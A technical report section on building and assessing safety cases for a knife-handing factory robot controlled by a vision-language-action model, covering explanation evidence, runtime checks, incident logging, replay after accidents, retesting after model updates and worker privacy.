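A longer search might find a reversal that needs just two changes. A claim of robustness needs a lower limit on the number of changes that cause a reversal, which requires a mathematical proof or an exhaustive search.

The team drew the argument in Goal Structuring Notation, a standard type of diagram in which rectangles contain claims, circles contain evidence, and a diamond marks a claim that still needs work.

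| Claim | Evidence | State |
|---|---|---|
| The data are suitable | None in this study | Undeveloped |
| The choice of algorithm weighed performance against explainability | AUC-ROC of the six models | Supported |
| Training respected the safety requirement | Influential cases | Partly supported |
| The software is correctly built | None in this study | Undeveloped |
| The model performs well | AUC-ROC of the six models | Supported |
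| The model is robust | Counterfactuals for one patient | Partly supported |
| The model relies on valid clinical factors | Feature importance, medical literature, clinicians' opinions | Supported |

For each of the last two claims, the team argued separately that the explanation method was a reasonable choice and that its result supports the claim. Ward and Habli's pattern makes a similar separation, which is worth copying because an assessor can accept the result and still reject the method.

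Jia and colleagues conclude that explanation methods are valuable in a safety case but can't assure safety alone. They note that the model would often need clinical trials before use, and that an explanation describes what a model does but doesn't show whether it should do it, which clinicians have to judge.

### What changes when the model moves a robot

Much of the ventilator evidence depends on the input being a table. Every feature has a medical name, so clinicians could compare the feature ranking with a checklist. A VLA receives image patches, and there is no agreed list of patches that should matter in a handover. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that highlighted image regions may not match any concept meaningful to people, and suggest testing for predefined concepts instead. At the bench, such tests would be similar to the hand and blade tests described earlier.

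Some of the methods also become harder to use. Software can instantly change a patient's oxygen level in a table, but the engineer needs a real knife or a good simulation to change a blade. The matrix H has one row and one column for each learned number, so a VLA with 7 billion learned numbers would need a matrix with about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries. The engineer would have to use a rough approximation, and the assessor would have to judge its error.

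The biggest difference is that a clinician can reject the ventilator model's advice, whereas a VLA's output moves the arm, which changes the VLA's next input. Suppose the VLA plans 20 short movements per handover and turns the knife the wrong way in one plan out of 10,000. If the errors were independent, about one handover in 500 would contain a wrong turn. In practice, the next plan might correct the error, or the arm might end up in a position that the VLA's training never covered, and the VLA might make further mistakes. Evidence about single predictions therefore can't establish how often whole handovers go wrong.

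Work on self-driving cars is closer to the robot's situation. *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (2024) proposes a framework called SafeX, in which monitors check the output of each driving module and generate explanations for users while the system runs. The engineer still has to show that the monitors work.

### Where current frameworks put explanations

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York, divides the safety case for a model into six stages: scope, requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, set out the evidence for each stage, such as data checks, development logs, test results and formal proofs. No stage lists explanations as a distinct type of evidence. Interpretability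 appears only as one of several wider design considerations, which must not compromise the safety requirements. The method focuses on conventional models, such as image classifiers, rather than generative ones.

Explanations can still help support the AMLAS claim that the test data are sufficient to verify what the safety requirement was meant to achieve. In the paper's example, a car has to recognise stop signs, and the tests vary rain, fog, lighting, damage and how much of the sign is hidden. Experts can list these conditions because they know what makes signs hard to see. Nobody has an equally good list of what might make a VLA turn a knife round, but experiments on the model's internal features can suggest more conditions to test.

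*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) presents the York BIG Argument, which covers the whole system around the model. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. The argument addresses safety alongside other ethical issues, connects technical evidence with social concerns, and builds on established safety practice. An engineer who followed it would have to consider, for example, that the worker bears the risk of a wrong explanation while the factory gets most of the benefit of the robot. The engineer would still have to choose the explanation method and decide how far to trust it.

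The EU-funded SAFEXPLAIN project, which ended in September 2025, started from functional safety. It aimed to make machine-learning software inherit safety requirements like any other software in a critical system, according to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 1*. SAFEXPLAIN's *AI-FSM* (2024) is an annex for engineers to use alongside their existing safety management. The project also developed "explainability by design", which builds explanation methods into a model's development from the start, according to HiPEAC's *Explainable AI for systems with functional safety requirements*. Of the four, SAFEXPLAIN is the most direct attempt to connect explanations with functional safety. Its case studies came from cars, railways and space, so an engineer would have to work out what counts as a sufficient explanation of a robot handover.

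*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives explanations a more explicit place, with categories for "causal/explanatory" arguments and "mechanistic" evidence. But it also states that the internal mechanisms of large neural networks can't be interpreted in causal or mechanistic terms, which suggests that the engineer may have little to put in these categories. The categories overlap by design. If the engineer strengthens a blade feature and measures how the arm turns, the experiment provides both mechanistic and empirical evidence, and he has to avoid counting it twice. The paper's case study is a government system for evaluating tenders, so it offers no guidance on physical contact.

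*Safety Cases* (2024), a paper on advanced AI, rates sixteen example arguments for practicality, strength and scalability. Arguments based on a model's written reasoning are among the highest-rated, although none of the sixteen gets full marks on all three criteria. This rating may not hold for robots, given the mixed results with DeepThinkVLA.

### An argument for the handle-first claim

No manufacturer appears to have published a safety case for a robot controlled by a VLA. Safety cases for the most capable general-purpose models are also new, and Feakins, Habli and Morgan call the debate about them "nascent" in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. The argument below is therefore hypothetical, and the factory would need it only if it couldn't fit a locked cover to the blade.

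The top claim is: "With the listed knives, at this bench and with this version of the model, the arm presents the blade to the worker's hand in at most 1 in 2,000 knife handovers." Three claims support it:

1. The arm rarely turns the blade towards the worker. The evidence is 6,000 handovers with no blade first, which is just enough for this limit by the 3/n rule.
2. Those handovers covered the conditions that affect which end the arm offers. The evidence is the 50 paired scenes and a set of experiments on a feature that seems to respond to blades.
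3. If the arm does turn the blade towards her, a separate check stops it before the knife comes within her reach. This check uses a second camera and a small network trained to find blades, and it tells the safety controller to hold the arm still. The evidence is a test with knives that the engineer has deliberately placed the wrong way round in the gripper.

For each item of evidence, the engineer should write down what would make it worthless, which assurance engineers call a defeater. Some defeaters show that the claim is false, as a blade-first handover at the bench might. Others show only that the evidence doesn't support the claim. If every knife in the 6,000 test handovers had a red handle, the arm may still be safe with blue-handled knives, but the tests provide little evidence of that.

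| Evidence | Doubt that could defeat it | How to answer the doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 6,000 handovers | The testers used a few similar knives, so the results amount to far fewer independent trials | Use many knives and analyse the results by knife |
| 6,000 handovers | Every knife lay the same way round in the tray | Randomise and record the starting position |
| Paired scenes | The engineer chose pairs that he expected to predict correctly | Have someone else choose them |
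| Feature experiments | The feature responds to handles or to long, thin shapes | Try other handles and blunt copies, and compare with random directions |
| Feature experiments | The VLA can recognise a blade without this feature | Switch off several related features together |
| Runtime check | The arm turns the knife after the check | Repeat the check until the worker has taken the knife |
| Runtime check | Glare hides the blade from the second camera too | Test reversed knives in the same glare |

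All three claims are also open to doubt because the model on the robot may differ slightly from the one the engineer studied. For example, Paterson and colleagues describe a developer storing a model's numbers less precisely so that it can run on a small computer. They recommend repeating the verification on the final hardware. The engineer should also repeat the feature experiments on the compressed model, because a feature found in the original may have a different effect in the compressed one.

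### Removing the internal evidence

The assessor might reject the feature experiments, for example because the supplier won't let anyone outside the company repeat them. This wouldn't change the limit of 1 in 2,000, which comes from the handovers alone, but it would weaken the safety case's second claim, that the tests covered the right conditions.

| Part of the argument | With the feature experiments | Without them |
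|---|---|---|
| Failure rate in the tested conditions | At most 1 in 2,000 | The same |
| Choice of test conditions | Experts' list, plus conditions that weakened the feature | Experts' list only |
| Small variations, such as a scratched blade | Some reason to expect the same behaviour | An assumption, unless the factory tests them |
| A new type of knife | A new series of tests, with a prediction of the result | A new series of tests |

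The last row needs justifying, because the engineer might hope to save time there. Suppose the factory buys knives with black-coated blades, and the feature experiments suggested that the VLA recognises a blade by its shape and not its shine. The engineer proposes a short confirmation test of 300 handovers. If none goes wrong, the result supports a failure rate of at most 1 in 100. That limit is 20 times higher than the claim allows, so the explanation would have to supply the rest of the evidence.

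An explanation that meets the requirement for the paired scenes can't justify a failure rate of 1 in 2,000 in conditions that nobody has tested. The requirement allows 5 wrong predictions in 50, which is compatible with an error rate of about 20%. Black-coated knives therefore need their own 6,000 test handovers, whether or not the assessor accepts the feature experiments.

An explanation must be much more certain to justify removing a precaution than to justify adding one. The experiments would therefore have been more useful if they had suggested that the VLA relies on shine, because the factory would then have had good reason to keep the black knives off the bench from the first day.

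### Evidence with a shared weakness

The arm and the runtime check can fail together, so the probability that a blade reaches the worker is

P(arm offers the blade) × P(check misses it, given that the arm offers the blade)

Suppose the arm offers the blade in 1 in 2,000 handovers and the check misses 1 reversed knife in 100 in ordinary light. If the two failures are unrelated, the worker meets a blade in 1 in 200,000 handovers. But if glare causes half of the arm's mistakes, and the check misses half of the blades in glare, the second probability is

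0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.255

and she meets a blade in about 1 in 7,800. The check makes the handover about four times safer, not a hundred times. A supplier who tested it only in ordinary light would not have found this out.

A simpler check would share fewer weaknesses with the VLA. The factory could print a marker on each handle and hold the arm still unless a reader at the handover point detects it on the worker's side. If glare hid the marker, the arm would stay still instead of presenting the blade to the worker. Someone could still put a marker on the wrong end, so the factory would have to inspect the knives. The safety case would rest mostly on the marker reader, which an engineer can test without understanding the VLA.

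Explanations can share a weakness too. In the ventilator argument, the same AUC-ROC table supports both the choice of algorithm and the claim that the model performs well. Using it twice is legitimate because the claims are different, but both would fail if a mistake in the data had inflated the scores. At the bench, the engineer might use the same 30 knives to find the blade feature, train the runtime check and run the handovers. If all 30 have red handles, all three results could be wrong for the same reason.

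### Confirmation bias and unearned confidence

Engineers write a safety case to support a claim, so they are likely to notice evidence that fits it. Searching through many features makes this bias worse. If an SAE has 4,096 features and each has a 1% chance of matching a few knife pictures by luck, about 41 will match. Engineers can then pick the most convincing one and, in good faith, call it a blade detector. They should therefore report how many features they examined and test the chosen one on new scenes.

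The ventilator study had a related problem. Its clinicians judged whether a finished ranking made medical sense, and experts can often find a reason why a plausible list is right. The clinicians could have written down the ranking they expected before seeing the model's. The team could also have mixed in a ranking from a model with random weights to check that the clinicians would reject it.

How much should a plausible explanation count? Bayes' rule gives a way to think about it:

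odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence if the claim is true) / P(evidence if the claim is false)

Suppose the engineer thinks the VLA is equally likely to be responding to the knife's blade or to its red handle, and a heat map then highlights the knife. He would expect such a map 95% of the time if the VLA responds to the blade, but also 80% of the time if it responds to the handle, because heat maps tend to highlight whole objects. The likelihood ratio is about 1.2, so his confidence that the VLA responds to the blade should rise from 50% to 54%. A second heat map from a similar method would add even less.

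The engineer then swaps in a knife with a blue handle, and the arm still turns it correctly. Suppose he would expect this result 95% of the time if the VLA responds to the blade and 10% of the time if it responds to red handles. The likelihood ratio is then 9.5, and his confidence that the VLA responds to the blade should rise from 50% to about 90%. These probabilities are guesses, so the percentages don't belong in a safety case. But the exercise makes him consider whether he would have seen the same evidence if he were wrong.

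The experiment with law students and the bail model suggests that people may not make this adjustment. One could conclude that safety cases should exclude explanations, as Taheri and colleagues withheld them from their plan checker, because an assessor can't disregard a convincing explanation after seeing it.

There are two good replies. First, the assessor can judge the handover tests and the runtime check, and record her verdict, before she reads the explanation. If the explanation then changes her mind, she has to name the claim it supports and the test that would have refuted that claim. This doesn't remove the bias, but it lets another assessor see where the bias may have entered.

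The second reply is that an explanation can also lower confidence. An engineer who discovers that the VLA relies on red handles has found a serious fault that would not have shown up in 6,000 handovers with red-handled knives. Leaving explanations out of the safety case would reduce the risk of false reassurance, but it would also make such faults less likely to be found. The argument for including explanations is therefore strongest when the engineer uses them to look for faults and reports everything he found, and weakest when he adds a heat map to a finished case.

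### A checklist for the assessor

1. Which claim does the explanation support, and how would the manufacturer word that claim without it? If the wording wouldn't change, the explanation is doing no work.
2. Did the explanation come from the version of the model that runs on the robot, including any compression?
3. Which rival explanations did the engineer test, and what would each have predicted?
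4. How many features, methods or scenes did he try before he chose the ones in the safety case?
5. Who chose the test scenes, and did that person know which result the engineer wanted?
6. Do the results concern whole handovers or only single predictions?
7. Which items of evidence share cameras, knives, training data or staff?
8. How often did the runtime check catch reversed knives in the conditions that mislead the VLA?
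9. Does the claim extend to any condition that the handover tests didn't cover? If so, the assessor should narrow the claim or ask for more tests.
10. Can someone outside the supplier repeat the experiments on the model?
11. Which result would make the manufacturer withdraw the claim, and has anyone tried to produce it?

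## Explaining incidents and reassessing after model updates

A safety case describes one version of the model at one bench. If the arm cuts someone, an investigator has to find out what that version did and why. If the supplier changes the model, the engineer has to find out which parts of the safety case still hold. Both depend on records the robot made beforehand.

### The ethical black box

Large aircraft have carried flight data recorders since 1958. *The case for an ethical black box* (Winfield and Jirotka, 2017) proposed an equivalent for robots, and *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) turned the idea into a draft standard for robots that interact with people. The recorder saves time-stamped data on the robot's sensors, motors and decisions. Data flows only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder can't affect the robot's behaviour.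 When the memory is full, new records overwrite the oldest.

The draft suits simple robots better than an arm with a VLA. It gives each decision a numerical code and an optional reason, such as "obstacle detected" when a wheeled robot turns left. A VLA doesn't choose from a numbered list, and any reason it generated for its own decision might be false. By default, the recorder saves motor positions every 2 seconds and a camera image every 10 seconds. An arm moving at 250 mm/s travels 50 cm between motor records.

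Manufacturers may record more often and add their own fields. But apart from labels and times, the only compulsory field in an operational record is a checksum, so a recorder that saved no movements could comply. The required checksum can detect accidental damage but not deliberate editing.

### Staged accidents

RoboTIPS, the project behind the recorder, tested it by staging accidents with volunteers and asking other volunteers to investigate. The investigators, who didn't know the scenario, questioned the witnesses and read the recorder's data.

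In the first scenario, a man lay injured on his kitchen floor while a care robot that should have called for help wandered about. Winfield (2022) reports in *Our first mock social robot accident and investigation* that the investigators correctly worked out the robot's role despite some unreliable testimony. He withheld the details because the team planned to run the scenario again. RoboTIPS (2025) reports that in a 2023 scenario that included a software virus, investigators also found out why a child's robot dog had started to misbehave.

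*A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes a third case more fully. Paul, a warehouse worker, wears a powered exoskeleton that helps him lift boxes. He gets into a scuffle with his supervisor, Mike, who falls and hurts his back. Paul then carries on alone, and a box falls on his face.

The investigators concluded with high confidence that the exoskeleton had lost power before the box fell, because every recorded value dropped to zero. The organisers had indeed disconnected the power as part of the scenario, but a broken recorder could also have produced zeros. The investigators therefore recommended a "heartbeat", a regular entry confirming that the robot is on and working.

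They couldn't establish whether Paul had pushed Mike. The log showed no movement of the exoskeleton's arms during the scuffle, which counted in Paul's favour, but a fault that day had kept his muscle-sensor readings out of the log.

The investigators found the data hard to interpret and wanted a tool that could plot it or play it back. In hindsight, they would have read the log before the interviews to ask better questions. They also warned that a log can be persuasive and misleading, because it records only part of what happened.

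The project had no comparison group that investigated without a recorder, so we can't tell how much the recorder helped. A power cut is also much easier to find than the reason a VLA turned a knife round.

### A log for the handover arm

*Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Robots* (2026) argues that methods that explain one prediction at a time can't reconstruct the sequence of decisions before an incident. The handover arm therefore has to record every plan. We assume the VLA plans twice a second from two images of 224 × 224 pixels, and each plan has 50 steps of seven numbers. We also assume each full camera frame takes 307,200 bytes, as in the draft standard's example.

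| Item | Contents | Data per second |
|---|---|---|
| Model's inputs | Exact pixels from both cameras, joint angles | 602 kB |
| Full camera frames | Six a second from each camera, for people to look at | 3,686 kB |
| Instruction and written reasoning | The text, and which plan used it | Under 1 kB |
| Random starting noise | 350 numbers per plan | 3 kB |
| Proposed action | The VLA's output before the controller changes it | 3 kB |
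| Controller's decision | Sensor readings, active limits and final command, 100 times a second | 20 kB |
| Selected internal activity | 64 SAE features at each of 50 positions in one layer | 51 kB |
| Versions and settings | Model, prompt, software and heartbeat | Under 1 kB |

Storing the seed would take up less space than storing the noise it generated, but another version of the software might generate different noise from the same seed. *IoXT* (2026) recommends that an incident record also include the sensors' calibration and condition, which would help identify a misaligned camera.

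The total is about 4.4 MB per second, or 126 GB in an eight-hour shift. A buffer that holds five shifts and overwrites the oldest data needs about 630 GB, which fits on an ordinary drive. The factory can then save 30 seconds of data around every stop, refused item and reported near miss. Twenty such events a day add about 650 GB a year.

### What an investigator can replay

The safety controller is the easiest part to replay, because the same readings and rules always lead to the same decision.

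To replay a VLA's plan, the engineer runs the saved inputs and noise through the same weights. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, note that the result may also depend on image preprocessing, run-time settings and any stored information the model looks up. Even when all of these are the same, a different graphics card may add numbers in a different order and change the last digits. A flow-matching model would normally still produce almost the same path, but in a model that uses action tokens, the difference can change the chosen bin and so the rest of the movement.

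The engineer can check the replay by comparing its SAE features with the saved ones. If they clearly differ, he isn't running the same model in the same way. If they match, he can recompute the other activations, so they don't need to have been stored. Storing all the activations in just the action-generating part of a model like π0.5 would take about 37 MB per second, assuming ten flow-matching steps per plan.

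Without the original noise, the engineer can only draw new samples. If 30 of 1,000 present the blade, he knows the model does this about 3% of the time in that scene, but not which internal activity preceded the injury. New samples are useful even when the noise is available, because one replay doesn't show whether the movement was typical or rare.

The engineer can use a replay to find out what the VLA would have planned if the worker's hand had been closed, but only for one half-second plan, because a replay cannot reproduce the worker's reactions.

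Replay is harder if the model runs on a supplier's servers, because the supplier may update or retire it before the investigation starts. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call for "model version attestation", a verifiable, time-stamped link between a behaviour and the exact model and settings that produced it. Until suppliers offer this, the factory could resubmit 100 saved inputs every day and look for changes in the output. This only works well if the supplier lets the factory fix the random noise the model uses to generate its output.

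Dehghantanha and Homayoun also observe that the people first affected by an incident often can't get the evidence most likely to explain it. The pump factory has its own logs, but the supplier has the weights and training data, and an inspector may get only what the two companies hand over. They recommend collecting the shortest-lived evidence first and grading each conclusion by the level of access investigators had. Nobody has yet tested their framework on a set of real investigations, but the first recommendation is sensible. After an injury, someone should save the buffer and block updates before anyone restarts the arm.

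### Documented incidents

Published investigations of injuries or near misses involving robots run by generative models are hard to find, and companies may keep their own investigations private. Thubron's *AI robots with the power to crush skulls?* reports the closest case here, an allegation in a lawsuit by Figure's former head of product safety that one of the company's robots malfunctioned and cut a quarter-inch gash in a steel refrigerator door. Figure denies his allegations and says it dismissed him for poor performance. The article doesn't identify the software controlling the robot. A log of proposed and final commands could show whether a model had requested the movement or the motors had failed to follow a harmless command.

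A fatal accident in 2018 involved conventional robots in an industrial cell, not a collaborative one. According to The Machine Record's *Employee Is Killed When Struck By A Robotic Arm*, a 63-year-old man adjusted a sensor and asked the operator to restart the equipment. He watched three robots complete two cycles without incident. During the third, he entered one robot's area, and the robot came down and struck his head.

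An investigator could use a log to establish when he entered, how fast the robot was moving, whether any sensor detected him, and whether the third cycle followed the same path as the first two, but not why he went in. If a programmed robot had taken a different path, the investigator would suspect a fault or a changed program. A VLA's path varies a little every time, so the man could have inferred less about the third cycle from two safe ones. The investigator would need the inputs and noise from all three cycles to distinguish normal variation from a response to the man's presence.

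### How an update can change the reasons

An update can leave the success rate unchanged while changing what the model responds to. If the new training recordings contain only blue-handled knives, the VLA may start to rely on the colour blue. A new camera may make blades look duller. Adding "work quickly" to the prompt may lead the VLA to favour a different grip.

Retraining can also damage skills that nobody meant to change. In *Mechanistic Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Models via Few-Shot Demonstrations*, Mitra, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained π0.5 to put a marker in a mug with a real arm, using 20 demonstrations and a standard fine-tuning method. It succeeded in 62.5% of 40 trials. When they trained it on that task together with a second one, placing a cube in a bowl, success with the marker fell to 37.5%. The numbers are small, but a drop from 25 successes to 15 is a good reason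 to retest existing tasks after teaching the arm a new one. The success rate of the version trained only on the marker task also fell by 40 percentage points when the form of the objects changed and by 32.5 when other objects lay nearby.

These figures measure performance and don't show whether the model's reasons changed. No study seems to have directly compared a VLA's explanations before and after an update. The nearest evidence comes from Swann and colleagues, who found that versions of π0.5 trained on different data had different shares of memorised features.

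A technique from the marker study might provide a quick check of whether old explanations still hold after a model update. Mitra and colleagues selected the 20 attention heads, out of 144 in π0.5's language model, whose activity best predicted the demonstrated actions. Attention heads are the units that pass information between vectors. The selection took about 12 seconds once they had saved the activations. An engineer could make this list before and after the update, although the study didn't test this use. Two unrelated lists would share about 20 × 20 / 144 = 2.8 heads, so an overlap of only four or five would suggest that the old explanations are out of date. A large overlap would be weaker evidence that they still hold, because the same heads could be carrying different information.

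### Which tests to repeat

An engineer can follow the signal from the cameras to the motors. If one part changes, every result that depends on that part or on anything after it may no longer hold.

| Change | Explanation tests to repeat | What can carry over |
|---|---|---|
| New weights, including compression | All of them | None of the explanations of the VLA |
| New or moved camera | Paired scenes, glare tests, feature experiments | The list of features to test |
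| New prompt | Paired scenes, tests of the written reasoning, feature experiments | The list of features to test |
| New sampling settings | Paired scenes, replay of recorded plans, tests of the written reasoning | The list of features to test |
| New knives, gloves or lighting | Paired scenes and feature experiments with the new item | Results for the old conditions |
| New safety controller software | Explanations of stops, warning times | Explanations of single VLA plans |

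If the knife has no locked cover, each of the first four changes also requires another 6,000 knife handovers, which take about 100 hours. New knives, gloves or lighting need their own series of handovers before the claim can include them. New controller software needs the controller's own safety tests, and more handovers if it changes how the arm carries out a plan. A factory that can't spare the time should accept fewer updates or fit the cover.

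The explanation tests should come before the handovers, because they are quicker and a failure may save the factory 100 hours. Even earlier, the engineer can run the new model on the log of the previous series and look for plans that turn the blade towards the worker. At 20 plans per handover, the log contains 120,000 plans, so this check takes under three and a half hours if the model needs 0.1 seconds for each. The handovers are still necessary if the check finds no such plans, because the log contains only situations that the old model encountered.

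### Signs that the safety case no longer fits

Conditions at the bench can change even when the model hasn't been updated. Regulators at the workshop reported by Abeywickrama and colleagues wanted assurance cases to state their assumptions about the robot's capabilities and surroundings. The factory can then monitor each assumption, for example by measuring the light at the bench or flagging instructions with words that the tests didn't include. A rise in the SAE's reconstruction error would also suggest that the model is receiving unfamiliar scenes.

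Counting blade-first handovers would be too slow a way to detect a problem. With 1,000 knife requests a year and a limit of 1 in 2,000, even four times the permitted rate means only two a year. Controller overrides are more frequent. Suppose the arm makes about 1,000 handovers a week and normally has two overrides in that time. If overrides occur independently, seven or more would happen by chance in about one week in 220. After such a week, the factory could reasonably take the knife off the bench until the engineer has found the cause.

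### Recording and the worker's privacy

The same log shows how fast the worker assembles pumps, when she takes a break and what she says near the microphone. An employer might use it to judge her performance, and she might then stop reporting near misses because each report saves a recording of her.

But recording less can also harm the person being recorded. In the staged exoskeleton accident, the missing data were from sensors on Paul's muscles. These were the most personal data the recorder was meant to collect, and they might have cleared him of blame.

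The factory can design the bench to reduce this conflict. Pointing the cameras away from her face or cropping it out keeps it from reaching the VLA or the log. This is better than blurring her face in the log, which would prevent an exact replay because the VLA received the unblurred image. The controller's numerical record is only 144 GB a year, so the factory can keep it for the one year that machinery law may require without also keeping a year of video. The arm keeps images for five shifts, which gives her a few days to report a near miss, and then overwrites them unless someone has saved them.

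The factory also needs rules on who can access the recordings. *IoXT* warns that records can expose sensitive data if access is unrestricted, and that someone could manipulate them if they are unprotected. The factory could encrypt the buffer so that a manager and a safety representative must open it together, and let the worker see any recording of her own accident. EU data protection law requires a stated purpose for personal data, and the factory should limit that purpose to safety. If it used AI to evaluate workers from the recordings, that system could count as high-risk under Annex III of the AI Act. The act's logging duties will apply to such systems from 2 December 2027, according to *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026).
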